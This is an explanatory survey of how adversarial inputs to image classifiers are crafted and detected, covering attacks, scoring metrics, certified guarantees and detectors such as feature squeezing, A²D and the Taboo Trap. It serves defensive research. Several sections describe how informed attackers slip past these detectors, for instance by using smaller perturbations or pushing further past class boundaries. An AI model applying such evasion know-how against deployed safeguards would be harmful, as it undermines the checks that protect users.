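# Detecting adversarial inputs from a model's behaviour, and what detection can guarantee

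## Adversarial inputs, detectors and how detectors are scored

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a set limit, so that a machine-learning model's answer turns from right to wrong. The standard illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attacked GoogLeNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. They moved every number in a photograph of a panda up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" and the altered copy "gibbon", although a person sees the same panda in both.

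Most of the evidence on the subject comes from image classifiers, though *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) also lists attacks on speech recognition, language processing and medical imaging.

A defender can train the model to answer correctly despite the adversarial change, which is called robust classification. Alternatively, the defender can let the model answer wrongly and rely on a detector, a rule that accepts or refuses each input before anyone uses the model's answer. Behavioural detectors decide based on how the model responds to the input, for instance on its scores for the different classes or on its activations, the numbers that units inside the network output. Researchers took up detection largely because robust classification was going badly. Carlini and Wagner (2017) wrote in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*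 that no defence had yet managed to classify adversarial examples correctly.

### Why small changes work, and how attackers find them

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the weakness with a single linear unit, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. If every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, an attacker who shifts each number by 0.01 in the direction that raises the output will raise it by 0.01 × 0.1 × 3,072, or about 3. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the output by about 0.06. The attacker can move the output further when the image has more numbers, even if each number still changes by only 0.01.

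Their measurements also show why a model's own confidence is a poor way to detect adversarial inputs. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which left the digits easy for people to read. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

The limit on the size of the change is called the perturbation budget, written ε, and size is measured with a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one number in the image. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two norms can rank changes in a different order. For example, an image from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour pictures in ten classes, contains 3,072 numbers. Shifting all of them by 8/255 gives a change of size 0.031 in ℓ∞ and 1.74 in ℓ2. Changing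 just one number from 0 to 1 gives a change of size 1 in both norms. A budget of ε = 0.1 in ℓ∞ therefore allows the first change but not the second, while a budget of ε = 1 in ℓ2 allows only the second. Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that neither norm matches human perception perfectly. The budget is also an assumption about the attacker, who may not keep to it.

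Most attacks follow the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, how fast the model's error grows as that pixel changes. Five of them recur throughout the literature on detection:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which produced the panda, takes one step of size ε on every pixel in the direction that increases the error: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J), where J is the error.
- The basic iterative method (BIM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) take many smaller steps and pull the image back inside the budget whenever it strays, with PGD starting from a random point near the original.
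- DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, introduced, treats the classifier as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest boundary between classes, and repeats until the answer flips.
- The Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack minimises the size of the change plus a penalty for failing to fool the model, and has a setting, κ, with which the attacker can demand that the wrong class win by a chosen margin over the runner-up.

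PGD is still the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025). Its standing goes back to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around an example and argued from the results that a model that withstands PGD should withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone. That argument concerns a classifier with no detector. Standard PGD pushes the image towards a wrong answer without accounting for whether a detector would flag it.

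### Detecting and refusing

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual arrangement in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*. If the detector accepts an input, the system returns the model's answer. If not, the system returns no label and does not try to guess what the original image was. It then needs a fallback, such as a human reviewer in content moderation, a second proof of identity at a face-recognition gate, or a safe stop in a self-driving car. How many refusals a system can tolerate depends heavily on that fallback, since stopping a car in traffic is more serious than asking someone for a second proof of identity.

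Some detectors are added to a model without changing it. Feature squeezing smooths the input and compares the model's predictions before and after. NIC, or network invariant checking, compares the activations inside the network with the patterns that clean inputs produce. Zhang and colleagues' detectors use a pretrained classifier's margin, which is the score of the chosen class minus the score of the runner-up. Other methods rerun the model on partly masked copies of the input. Although the model needs no retraining, several detectors of this kind are themselves neural networks trained on clean and attacked images.

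Other methods require training the model itself to support detection. *The Taboo Trap* (Shumailov, Mullins and colleagues, 2018) trains a model to avoid certain activations on normal inputs, so that their appearance signals an attack. The Certifiable Taboo Trap belongs to the same family. *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2019) describes trapdoors, which are weaknesses that the owner plants in the model to attract attacks. An owner who cannot retrain a deployed model cannot use these methods. Retraining lets the owner secretly choose which activations are taboo or what the planted weakness looks like, and change that choice later.

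### What the attacker knows

Keeping a detector secret helps only against some attackers. Carlini and Wagner (2017) classify attackers by what they know about the detector. A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the detector and attacks the model as if it were undefended. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but not its exact parameters. This attacker can train a substitute and attack that instead. The attack often works on the original too, because adversarial examples that fool one model tend to fool others. A perfect-knowledge attacker has both the model and the detector, and can search for an input that gets past both. An attack built with knowledge of the detector is called adaptive.

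Shan and colleagues similarly rank adversaries as static, skilled or oracle. Their skilled adversary knows that the model contains trapdoors but not the trapdoors' shape or location. Shumailov and colleagues' corresponding "grey-box" attacker knows that a Taboo Trap is in use but not which behaviour is taboo.

The term "white-box" is ambiguous because it can refer to access to the model or to the detector. In Shan and colleagues' basic setting, the attacker has all the model's weights but no access to the detector. A high detection rate against a "white-box" attack may therefore have been measured against an attacker who didn't know there was a detector to evade.

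To decide which attacker a defender should plan for, Shumailov and colleagues appeal to a principle that the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883, that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except a secret key is public. On that view, it is fair to test against an attacker who lacks the key, provided the defender can keep it secret and replace it after a leak. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), a study of common errors in the field, cites the same principle but is stricter, recommending white-box attacks wherever possible.

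### Rates, thresholds and AUC

Most detectors compute a suspicion score for each input and flag the input when the score exceeds a threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful adversarial examples that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Aldahdooh and colleagues count only successful attacks, meaning those that fooled the model, because an altered image that the model still classifies correctly has done no damage, and including such images can raise or lower the TPR for reasons unrelated to safety.

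Lowering the threshold can only raise both rates, so a TPR is of little use without the FPR at the same threshold. Carlini and Wagner tested two detectors trained on attacked images on CIFAR-10. When set to catch 70% of attacks, the detectors also rejected 40% of clean images, even though the attacker did not know about the detector.

To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers plot TPR against FPR across all thresholds and report the area under the curve, the AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting one half. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) defines it this way for the closely related task of spotting inputs unlike the training data. Suppose three adversarial inputs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The adversarial input scores higher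 in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A detector can have a high AUC and still be useless. Suppose 1% of clean inputs score above every adversarial input and the other 99% score below them all. The AUC is 0.99, but the detector catches no adversarial inputs at any threshold that keeps the FPR under 1%. *Dos and Don'ts* therefore recommends computing the area only up to the highest FPR the application can tolerate.

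### Base rates

Even a detector with a high TPR and a low FPR can raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose that 1,000,000 inputs reach a model, that 100 of them are adversarial, and that the detector has a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 1%. It flags 99 of the attacks. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 clean inputs, which makes 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of the inputs it flags are adversarial.

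In general, if a share p of all inputs is adversarial,

share of alarms that are real = p · TPR / (p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR).

When 1 in 10,000 inputs is adversarial, the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on the FPR. Over a million inputs, raising the TPR from 99% to 100% adds one true alarm, while cutting the FPR from 1% to 0.01% removes about 9,900 false ones, leaving roughly half of all alarms real.

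Security researchers met this problem long before adversarial examples. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) considers a hypothetical small computer network with 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need an FPR of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson expected staff to learn to ignore the alarm if a much smaller share were real. A system that refuses inputs automatically doesn't rely on staff heeding alarms in quite the same way, but somebody still has to deal with all 9,999 wrongly refused inputs.

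The analogy is limited because attackers choose how many adversarial inputs to send, so p is not fixed, and it can't be estimated from a test set that is half adversarial. Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting past the detector, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

### Tests and proofs

All these rates come from running particular attacks and counting the outcomes. Carlini and Wagner's 2016 paper states that an attack gives only an upper bound on a classifier's robustness, and that a lower bound requires a proof. An attack that succeeds with a change of size 1.2 shows that the model is not safe at 1.2, but a failed attack shows only that this search found nothing. Likewise, a TPR of 100% against PGD means that the detector caught every PGD input it was tested on, and a better attack may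 still evade it.

Certified detection replaces the count with a proof under stated assumptions. What it proves can be either of two quite different things.

A no-miss guarantee covers every successful adversarial example within the budget ε. In Zhang and colleagues' definition, the detector must flag any input x′ that is at most ε from a clean input x if the model's answers for x and x′ differ. The guarantee holds however the attacker found x′, so a new attack method cannot break it. It does not cover changes larger than ε.

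A detector with a no-false-alarm guarantee never flags a clean input, so any input it flags is adversarial. Zhang and colleagues attribute this kind of guarantee to the Certifiable Taboo Trap. The proof has to define which inputs count as clean, and the guarantee's practical value depends largely on whether real inputs fit that definition.

A detector can guarantee that it never misses an attack by refusing every input, but its false positive rate (FPR) is then 100%. It can guarantee that it never raises a false alarm by refusing nothing, but its true positive rate (TPR) is then zero. The value of a no-miss guarantee therefore depends on the detector's FPR, and that of a no-false-alarm guarantee on its TPR.

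A detector sometimes cannot meet both the no-miss and the no-false-alarm guarantee. Suppose two clean photographs lie within ε of each other and the model gives them different answers. By Zhang and colleagues' definition, each is an adversarial version of the other, so the no-miss guarantee requires the detector to flag them, which the no-false-alarm guarantee forbids. A detector can meet both guarantees only if ε is smaller than the distance between any two clean inputs that the model answers differently.

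## Detectors that read the responses of an unmodified model

Most detectors have neither guarantee. They rely on the observation that a model tends to respond differently to adversarial inputs than to clean ones, so a rule that measures this difference can flag adversarial inputs. Detectors differ in which response they measure, and this largely determines how much computation they need and which attacks they miss.

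Detectors also differ in the data used to build them. Aldahdooh and colleagues call a detector supervised if its designer trained it on both adversarial and clean inputs, and unsupervised if the designer used only clean inputs. A supervised detector may learn features specific to the attacks in its training set and miss other attacks. For an unsupervised detector, the designer scores a sample of clean inputs and sets the threshold so that the detector wrongly flags, say, 5% of them. This roughly fixes the FPR in advance, but the designer can measure the TPR only by testing the detector on adversarial inputs.

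### Comparing the answers on an image and a simplified copy

An image usually contains more detail than a classifier needs. People can read a handwritten digit in pure black and white as easily as in 256 shades of grey, but the extra shades let an attacker make small changes. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) proposed removing the extra detail and comparing the model's answers before and after. If the answers differ a lot, the original answer probably depended on detail that a person would ignore.

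They used three ways of simplifying an image, which they call squeezers:

- Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel to one of a few values. To keep i bits, it multiplies a pixel value between 0 and 1 by 2^i − 1, rounds to the nearest whole number, and divides by 2^i − 1 again. With one bit, every pixel becomes 0 or 1.
- Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window, such as 2 × 2 pixels.
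- Non-local smoothing finds similar patches elsewhere in the image and averages them.

Different squeezers undo different attacks. If an attacker raises a dark pixel from 0.1 to 0.4, one-bit rounding still turns it into 0, so rounding removes most of an attack that changes every pixel of a digit slightly. An attack that flips a few pixels from black to white survives rounding, but median smoothing removes it because a lone white pixel has black neighbours.

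The detector then compares two lists of class probabilities, g(x) for the original image and g(x_sq) for the squeezed copy, by adding up the absolute differences:

score = ‖g(x) − g(x_sq)‖₁.

Suppose a model with three classes assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 to the original, and 0.2, 0.8 and 0 to the copy. The score is 0.7 + 0.7 + 0 = 1.4, on a scale from 0 to 2. If there are several squeezers, the detector uses the largest score.

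Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that no more than 5% of the clean images in a training set scored above it. The threshold was 0.0029 for MNIST but 1.14 for CIFAR-10 and 1.21 for ImageNet. Squeezing barely changes the model's answer on a clean digit but changes it much more on a small colour picture. A score of 1.14 means that 57% of the probability has moved to other classes, and an adversarial picture whose probabilities shift less than that goes undetected.

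Against eleven attacks by an attacker unaware of the detector, the best combinations of squeezers had these rates:

| Dataset | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 85.9% | 8.3% |

Detection rates for individual attacks varied widely around the averages. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught every example from the ℓ2 version of the CW attack, but only 21% of those from FGSM and 55% of those from BIM. These last two, which are among the oldest attacks and those needing the least computation, evaded detection most often. Xu and colleagues suspect this is because FGSM and BIM change the image more than CW does, and the detector's squeezers are suited to reversing small changes.

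The TPR also fell quickly when they allowed fewer false alarms. They compared feature squeezing with MagNet, a detector built on an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress and rebuild its input). At MagNet's FPR of 1.28% on CIFAR-10, feature squeezing caught 62% of successful attacks and MagNet caught 50%. At an FPR of 0.40% on MNIST, feature squeezing caught 79% and MagNet caught 96%. False alarms matter a lot when attacks are rare, so these figures are probably more useful than the ones at an FPR of 5%.

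Feature squeezing trains no auxiliary network. It needs one extra run of the model per squeezer, so the CIFAR-10 version runs the model four times for each image. Xu and colleagues point to proposals that apply the same idea beyond images, such as correcting the spelling of a text before a toxicity filter reads it, or lowering the sampling rate of a voice command. They also tested an attacker who knew of the detector, but only on MNIST. The attacker succeeded on 68% of digits with no limit on the change, and on 1% when the change was limited to 0.3 in ℓ∞.

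### Unusual activations across the layers

Feature squeezing uses only the model's final output. A second group of detectors uses the activations of intermediate layers, on the theory that these are unusual when the model misclassifies an adversarial image.

NIC (2019) builds a separate model of normal behaviour for each layer. According to *Selective and Features based Adversarial Example Detection* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2021), it tracks the distribution of activation values within a layer and which units in the next layer become active as a result, which its designers call provenance. NIC learns both from clean inputs and uses a one-class classifier, which draws a boundary around normal examples and flags whatever falls outside. Its reported results were better than those of its rivals, but Aldahdooh and colleagues list complaints from later work that it performs inconsistently,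 adds many parameters and runs slowly.

In *DLA* (Dense-Layer-Analysis), Sperl, Kao and colleagues (2019) used a second neural network to learn how the model normally behaves. This network reads only the activations of the model's dense layers, in which every unit receives input from every unit of the layer before. The defender first attacks the model to produce adversarial examples, then runs clean and adversarial inputs through it and records the dense-layer activations, and finally trains the second network, called the "alarm model", to tell the two sets of recordings apart. In use, the alarm model reads the activations while the original model classifies the input.

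Sperl and colleagues report that the method detected attack methods the alarm model had not seen in training. This matters because the method is supervised and might otherwise recognise only the attacks it was trained on. They also report that attackers who knew of the detector could not easily bypass it. They tested it on image, text and audio models, so it is one of the few early detectors with results on language.

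Activations can reveal a change too small to see in the image. *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* (Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues, 2020) argues that each layer of a typical network can stretch the difference between two inputs, and that these stretches multiply. If each of ten layers could stretch a difference by a factor of 1.5, together they could stretch it by a factor of up to 58. The change may therefore be large by the last layers, and it must have some effect there to change the answer.

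One detector uses an autoencoder at each of several layers, trained only on the activations from clean images. An autoencoder reconstructs activations poorly when they are unlike those it was trained on. The detector records the reconstruction error and the length of the compressed code at each layer, then passes these numbers to a small classifier, which can be supervised or one-class.

The experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) broadly fit the argument. FGSM examples already stood out in the early layers, while DeepFool, CW and PGD examples stood out only near the end of the network. The reconstruction error was considerably more informative than the length of the code.

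Wójcik and colleagues made the test harder by counting images with added noise as normal, so the detector could not succeed by flagging every disturbance. But they trained the supervised version on a tenth of the test set, which made its task easier because that tenth contained the same kind of attack as the rest. A real defender rarely knows the attack that well. All five attacks were standard ones designed to fool the classifier, but not to evade the detector.

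Aldahdooh and colleagues' own detector, SFAD, trains even more auxiliary components, with a classifier on each of the last three layers of the original network and a fourth on top of those three. It is unsupervised, and its thresholds are set to reject 10% of clean images. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of ImageNet pictures, it detected at least 89.8% of examples from every attack except PGD, for which the average was as low as 65%. Some of these attacks assumed full knowledge of the classifier but not of the detector, which is a weaker test than assuming knowledge of both.

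Zhang and colleagues place two later detectors, ContraNet and U-CAN, in the same group, since both add networks of this kind. ContraNet trains a generator to rebuild the input from the class the model has chosen, and treats the input as suspicious if the rebuilt version matches it poorly. It does not scale to the full ImageNet collection. U-CAN, from 2025, attaches projection layers to the intermediate features, along with components modelled on ArcFace, a face-recognition method that pushes classes apart by angle. It then looks for anomalies without using adversarial examples.

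An informed attacker can follow an auxiliary network's gradients as well as the classifier's, a drawback that a fixed rule may not have. Xu and colleagues made this objection to MagNet, because an attacker can differentiate its whole pipeline.

### Counting the steps to a different answer

The A²D detector attacks a suspect image and measures how long the attack takes to change the model's classification. In *Attack as Defense*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021) reasoned that training pushes ordinary images well away from the boundaries between classes, whereas an attacker wants the smallest change that will work and so tends to stop just across a boundary. The defender's attack should therefore take longer to succeed on a clean image than on an adversarial one.

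They first checked the premise with the CLEVER score, which estimates the smallest change that would alter the model's answer. On MNIST, clean digits averaged 3.56, FGSM examples 0.11 and CW examples 0.0004. The gap was much less reliable on CIFAR-10, where clean images averaged 0.39 and CW examples 0.0005, but FGSM examples averaged 0.27. FGSM takes one step of fixed size, so its examples can land some distance beyond the decision boundary.

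Computing a CLEVER score took about 450 seconds for one MNIST digit and 1,150 seconds for one CIFAR-10 image, which is too slow for a detector. A²D instead uses the number of steps an iterative attack needs to succeed. FGSM doesn't work here because it always takes one step.

In 2024 Zhao, Chen and colleagues, in *Attack as Detection*, gave the method in a version that needs only clean examples:

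1. Choose an iterative attack, such as BIM, and make it stop as soon as the model's answer changes.
2. Run it on 1,000 clean images and record the number of steps for each. If the counts do not roughly follow a bell curve, transform them until they do. Compute their mean μ and standard deviation σ.
3. When a new input x arrives, run the same attack on it and count the steps, α.
4. Compute z = (α − μ)/σ, the number of standard deviations by which the count differs from the clean average.
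5. Flag the input if z is below a threshold h. They used h = −1.28, below which 10% of a bell curve lies.

With BIM on CIFAR-10, clean images needed an average of 65 queries to the model to change class, and adversarial ones needed 14. If each query counts as one step, the mean is 65, and the standard deviation is 20 (a figure chosen for illustration), the detector flags any input that changes class in fewer than 65 − 1.28 × 20 = 39.4 steps.

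An input that changes class after 14 steps has z = (14 − 65)/20 = −2.55, and the detector flags it. One that changes class after 70 steps has z = 0.25 and passes. A clean but ambiguous picture that changes class after 36 steps has z = −1.45 and causes a false alarm. An adversarial picture that the attacker has pushed well past the boundary may take 45 steps to change class, which gives z = −1.0, and the detector misses it. The defender can stop each run after 39 steps, because any input that hasn't changed class by then will pass.

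The full system, which needs no auxiliary network, combines four attacks and flags an input when at least two of them flag it. Two are versions of BIM, one using the ℓ∞ norm and the other ℓ2. JSMA changes one pixel at a time, choosing the most influential one. The fourth is a decision-based attack, which uses only the model's answers, not its gradients.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a supervised variant. It stores the step counts of 1,000 clean and 1,000 adversarial images, finds the 100 stored counts closest to those of the new input, and takes a majority vote. In these tests the attacker did not know about the detector:

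| Dataset | Variant | TPR, FGSM | TPR, JSMA | TPR, DeepFool | TPR, CW | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clean examples only | 99.1% | 99.8% | 100% | 95.7% | 5.2% |
| MNIST | Majority vote | 99.2% | 100% | 100% | 99.4% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Clean examples only | 70.8% | 98.2% | 98.5% | 78.9% | 9.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Majority vote | 82.9% | 98.7% | 99.4% | 89.9% | 7.6% |
| ImageNet | Clean examples only | 97.2% | 100% | 99.4% | 96.4% | 11.8% |
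| ImageNet | Majority vote | 90.0% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 94.4% | 10.8% |

Having adversarial examples in advance helped most on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it lowered the TPR for FGSM. The low TPR for FGSM on CIFAR-10 is expected from the CLEVER scores. On another CIFAR-10 model, which classified only 80.3% of test images correctly, BIM used as a detector had an AUC of just 0.71 against FGSM. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the model, since a poor classifier leaves clean images close to the boundaries too. On a model with 96.2% accuracy, the AUC was 0.998, but that test used a different version of FGSM, so the better model may not explain the whole improvement.

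The step count can also be a coarse measure. On ImageNet, BIM needed an average of one query to change the answer on an adversarial photograph and four on a clean one. With counts that low, the owner can hardly adjust the threshold to get a false positive rate of 1%. JSMA allows finer adjustment, with averages of 6 and 67. The decision-based attack suits an owner who wants to keep the model's weights private, but it averaged 451 queries per clean photograph.

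Zhang and colleagues tested A²D again in 2026 on ViT-B/16, an image classifier that uses the transformer architecture, as language models do. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, A²D had a TPR of 89.5% and an FPR of 11.2%, both worse than those of their own certified detectors. If 1 in 10,000 inputs were adversarial, A²D would raise about 1,250 false alarms for every adversarial input it detected.

The design's weak point is that an attacker can raise the step count by continuing past the boundary. In 2021 Zhao and colleagues reported that combining A²D with adversarial training (training the model on attacked images) cut the success of informed attackers on CIFAR-10 from 72% to 0%. But this combination requires retraining, so an owner who can't change the model can't use it.

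A high step count does not prove that an input is clean either. The 2024 work also covered backdoored images, which contain a trigger that someone trained the model to respond to. Their CLEVER scores were about twice those of clean images, because a trigger has to work on many different images. A detector that flags only inputs that change class easily will miss them, and Zhao and colleagues used a separate test for backdoored images.

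### Sensitivity to noise, and explanations as a signal

A detector can also probe an input with less computation by adding noise and measuring what changes. *PASA* (Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues, 2024) measures how much noise changes the model's prediction and its feature attribution, a map that gives each part of the input a share of the credit for the prediction. It then compares the two changes with thresholds learned from clean inputs. It needs neither adversarial examples nor an auxiliary network.

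The detector also uses the attribution map because two inputs can receive the same answer for different reasons. Noise may barely change a prediction but noticeably shift the parts of the image that support it, so using both signals may catch inputs that the prediction alone would miss.

Random noise is a weaker probe than the directed steps of A²D, because random shifts mostly cancel out. But the defender doesn't have to keep perturbing the input until the model's answer changes, which can take dozens of steps.

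Bhusal and colleagues tested PASA on image and non-image data with FGSM, PGD, BIM and CW attacks of varying strength. None of these attacks, in its standard form, is designed to evade a detector. PASA's AUC was on average 14% higher on CIFAR-10 and 35% higher on ImageNet than that of earlier unsupervised statistical detectors. A higher AUC does not guarantee a higher true positive rate at a low false positive rate.

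A recent re-test of AmI, another detector based on explanations, shows how much a detector's performance can depend on one setting. AmI, from 2018, works on face recognition. It identifies the units that respond to features people can name, such as eyes and noses, then makes a copy of the model with those units strengthened and the rest weakened. If the copy disagrees with the original, AmI flags the image. In *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, Ma and Ye (2025) ran the published code at its default settings. AmI caught 19% of adversarial examples from one attack that sticks a patch on the image, whereas its designers had reported 97%.

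Ma and Ye recovered the 97% by changing β, which controls how far AmI strengthens the chosen units, from 60 to 8. To match the published figures for other attacks, they had to set β to 12 for FGSM, 14 for BIM and 19 for one attack that uses printed glasses. A defender who doesn't know which attack is coming can't tell which value to use.

The published test set also contained only adversarial images, so it could not reveal false alarms. Ma and Ye ran AmI, with β set to 5, on 6,705 images from a CW attack. AmI flagged all 1,320 images that the face-recognition model misclassified, but it also flagged 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 that the model classified correctly despite the attack.

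## The Taboo Trap: training a model never to produce certain activations

A detector for an unmodified model relies on whatever differences ordinary training leaves between the model's responses to clean and adversarial inputs. An owner who can retrain the model can try to create such a difference deliberately. In the Taboo Trap, Shumailov and colleagues train a model never to produce certain activations, so any that appear signal an attack. Anderson and Shumailov, in *Situational Awareness and Adversarial Machine Learning*, compare this to a well-spoken child who starts school and within a week or two is using words a grandmother would not approve of, so the family can tell that the child has been in new company.

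### Setting the thresholds and retraining

The main version of the method puts a cap on the activations in each layer:

1. Run the training images through the trained model. For each image, record the largest activation in each layer.
2. For each layer l, take a chosen percentile of the recorded values as the threshold α_l.
3. Retrain the model with a penalty for activations above the thresholds.
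4. In use, compare every activation with its layer's threshold and flag the input if any activation is higher.

The retraining minimises

L = L_SGD + λ Σ f_t(A_n).

Here L_SGD is the ordinary classification error, A_n denotes all the activations image n produces, and the sum runs over a batch of training images. The function f_t counts the activations above their thresholds, and λ sets the weight of this count relative to the classification error.

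Suppose there are 1,000 training images and the owner chooses the 1st percentile, the setting Shumailov and colleagues used to compare their method with others. In one layer, the tenth-smallest of the 1,000 recorded values is 2.0, so α = 2.0. About 99% of the training images exceed this threshold at first, so retraining has to change the model considerably.

One of these images produces activations of 0.5, 1.2, 2.6 and 3.1 in this layer. Two exceed 2.0, so f_t = 2. If the classification error is 0.30 and λ is 0.1, the loss for this image is 0.30 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.50. After retraining, the same image produces 0.5, 1.1, 1.7 and 1.9, so it passes. An adversarial copy that produces 0.6, 1.0, 1.8 and 2.3 sets off the alarm. Another adversarial copy whose largest activation is 1.95 passes, even if the model misclassifies it.

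The printed formulas need two corrections. The detection rule flags an input when f_t(A_n) ≥ 0, but f_t is a count and is never negative, so the rule would flag every input. The condition should be f_t(A_n) > 0. The count also doesn't work as a penalty in gradient-based training, because lowering an activation from 3.1 to 2.9 leaves the count unchanged and the gradient at zero. The penalty has to grow with the size of the violation. In the example, it could be the total excess, 0.6 + 1.1 = 1.7.

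Shumailov and colleagues retrain in rounds until the detector flags no test images, raising λ and lowering the learning rate if the loss stops falling. The retrained models were about as accurate on clean images as the originals. But an owner who uses the test images to decide when to stop training can't also use them to estimate the false positive rate, which will probably be higher on new images.

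### Detection rates

Shumailov and colleagues tested the trap on three networks: LeNet5, a small classifier for MNIST digits, and M-CifarNet and the larger ResNet18, both for CIFAR-10. They report an FPR under 1% throughout, although their results also list 2% of correctly classified clean images as flagged. These are the shares of successful attacks that the trap caught:

| Attack | LeNet5 | M-CifarNet | ResNet18 |
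|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.02 | 7% | 4% | 1% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.04 | 27% | 6% | 16% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.08 | 73% | 30% | 91% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 88% | 64% | 92% |
| PGD, ε = 0.07 | 63% | 79% | 94% |
| PGD, ε = 0.5 or 1.0 | 64% | 79% | 94% |
| DeepFool, 1 step | 7% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepFool, 3 steps | 13% | 3% | 3% |
| DeepFool, 5 steps | 14% | 3% | 5% |

The trap catches large changes much more often than small ones. DeepFool stops as soon as it crosses a class boundary, which probably explains why it rarely pushes an activation over a threshold. The PGD rates hardly vary with the budget, even though a budget of 1.0 lets the attacker change any pixel to any value. The attack probably made changes of about the same size whatever the limit.

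An attacker can exploit this by choosing a smaller ε. At ε = 0.02, M-CifarNet classified only 4% of the FGSM images correctly, and the trap flagged 4% of the rest. About 92% of the images were therefore misclassified and not flagged, compared with about 36% at ε = 0.1. On ResNet18, this share was about 55% at ε = 0.04 but under 8% at ε = 0.1.

The DeepFool results also show why it matters to count only successful attacks. After five steps, the trap on ResNet18 flagged 71% of the altered images that the model still classified correctly, but only 5% of those that fooled it. Counting both groups together would give a detection rate of about 22%.

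Harmless inputs can also push activations outside their usual range if they come from a different source. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) reports this for a digit classifier trained on MNIST and run on USPS, another collection of handwritten digits. That network had no taboos, but the same shift would set off a Taboo Trap. An FPR measured on MNIST may therefore underestimate the FPR on a device that reads other people's handwriting. The paper also uses PGD to find small input changes that push activations out of range, so an attacker could cause false alarms on purpose.

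### Stopping cheap attacks on small devices

The designers wanted a detector for small, battery-powered devices, which may not have the computing power to run a second network. They compared the trap on LeNet5 with MagNet and with SafetyNet, which uses a separate classifier to examine patterns of activations. LeNet5 itself needs 961,000 multiply-accumulate operations per image, and the percentages are relative to that:

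| Detector | FGSM caught | DeepFool caught | Extra operations | Extra parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo Trap | 99% | 14% | 0 | 0 |
| MagNet | 100% | 100% | 190,000 (20%) | 297 |
| SafetyNet, 1 layer | 92% | 82% | 34.8 million (3,622%) | 5.95 million |
| SafetyNet, 3 layers | 98% | 92% | 21.8 million (2,265%) | 4.86 million |

The Taboo Trap's zero counts only multiplications, so it leaves out the small amount of work needed to compare activations with the thresholds. The saving over SafetyNet is very large. Compared with MagNet, the Taboo Trap saves a fifth of the model's own computation but loses nearly all detection of DeepFool. The FGSM column is an easy test because it uses ε = 0.8, enough to turn a black pixel light grey. SafetyNet had the advantage of training on DeepFool examples.

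Shumailov and colleagues concede that iterative methods such as DeepFool, and PGD with a search for the smallest change that works, can break the defence. They say it is meant instead to stop attacks that take little compute and can be run at scale. Their example is FGSM with a large ε, whose images transfer readily to other models.

This defence of the method is only partly convincing, because FGSM takes the same amount of computation at any ε, and small changes can transfer as well. *Sitatapatra* (Shumailov, Gao and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up that tried to block such transfer, began by measuring it on ordinary models. FGSM images made against one copy of M-CifarNet at ε = 0.02 reduced the accuracy of a second copy, trained from a different random start, from 90% to 24%. An attacker also needs to compute an iterative attack only once if the result works on every device of the same model.

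Even an alarm that misses many attacks can be useful if the system has a sensible fallback. In *New Directions?*, a chapter of his security engineering textbook, Ross Anderson, one of the trap's designers, suggests that a car could switch to a less sensitive "limp-home" mode instead of stopping completely.

### The forbidden behaviour as a key

The owner can forbid different activations in each product. Shumailov and colleagues treat this choice as the secret key in Kerckhoffs's principle. *Detecting Adversarial Examples via Key-based Network* (2018) presents a similar idea from around the same time. Its key determines a code for each class, and its detector looks for inputs whose output matches none of the codes.

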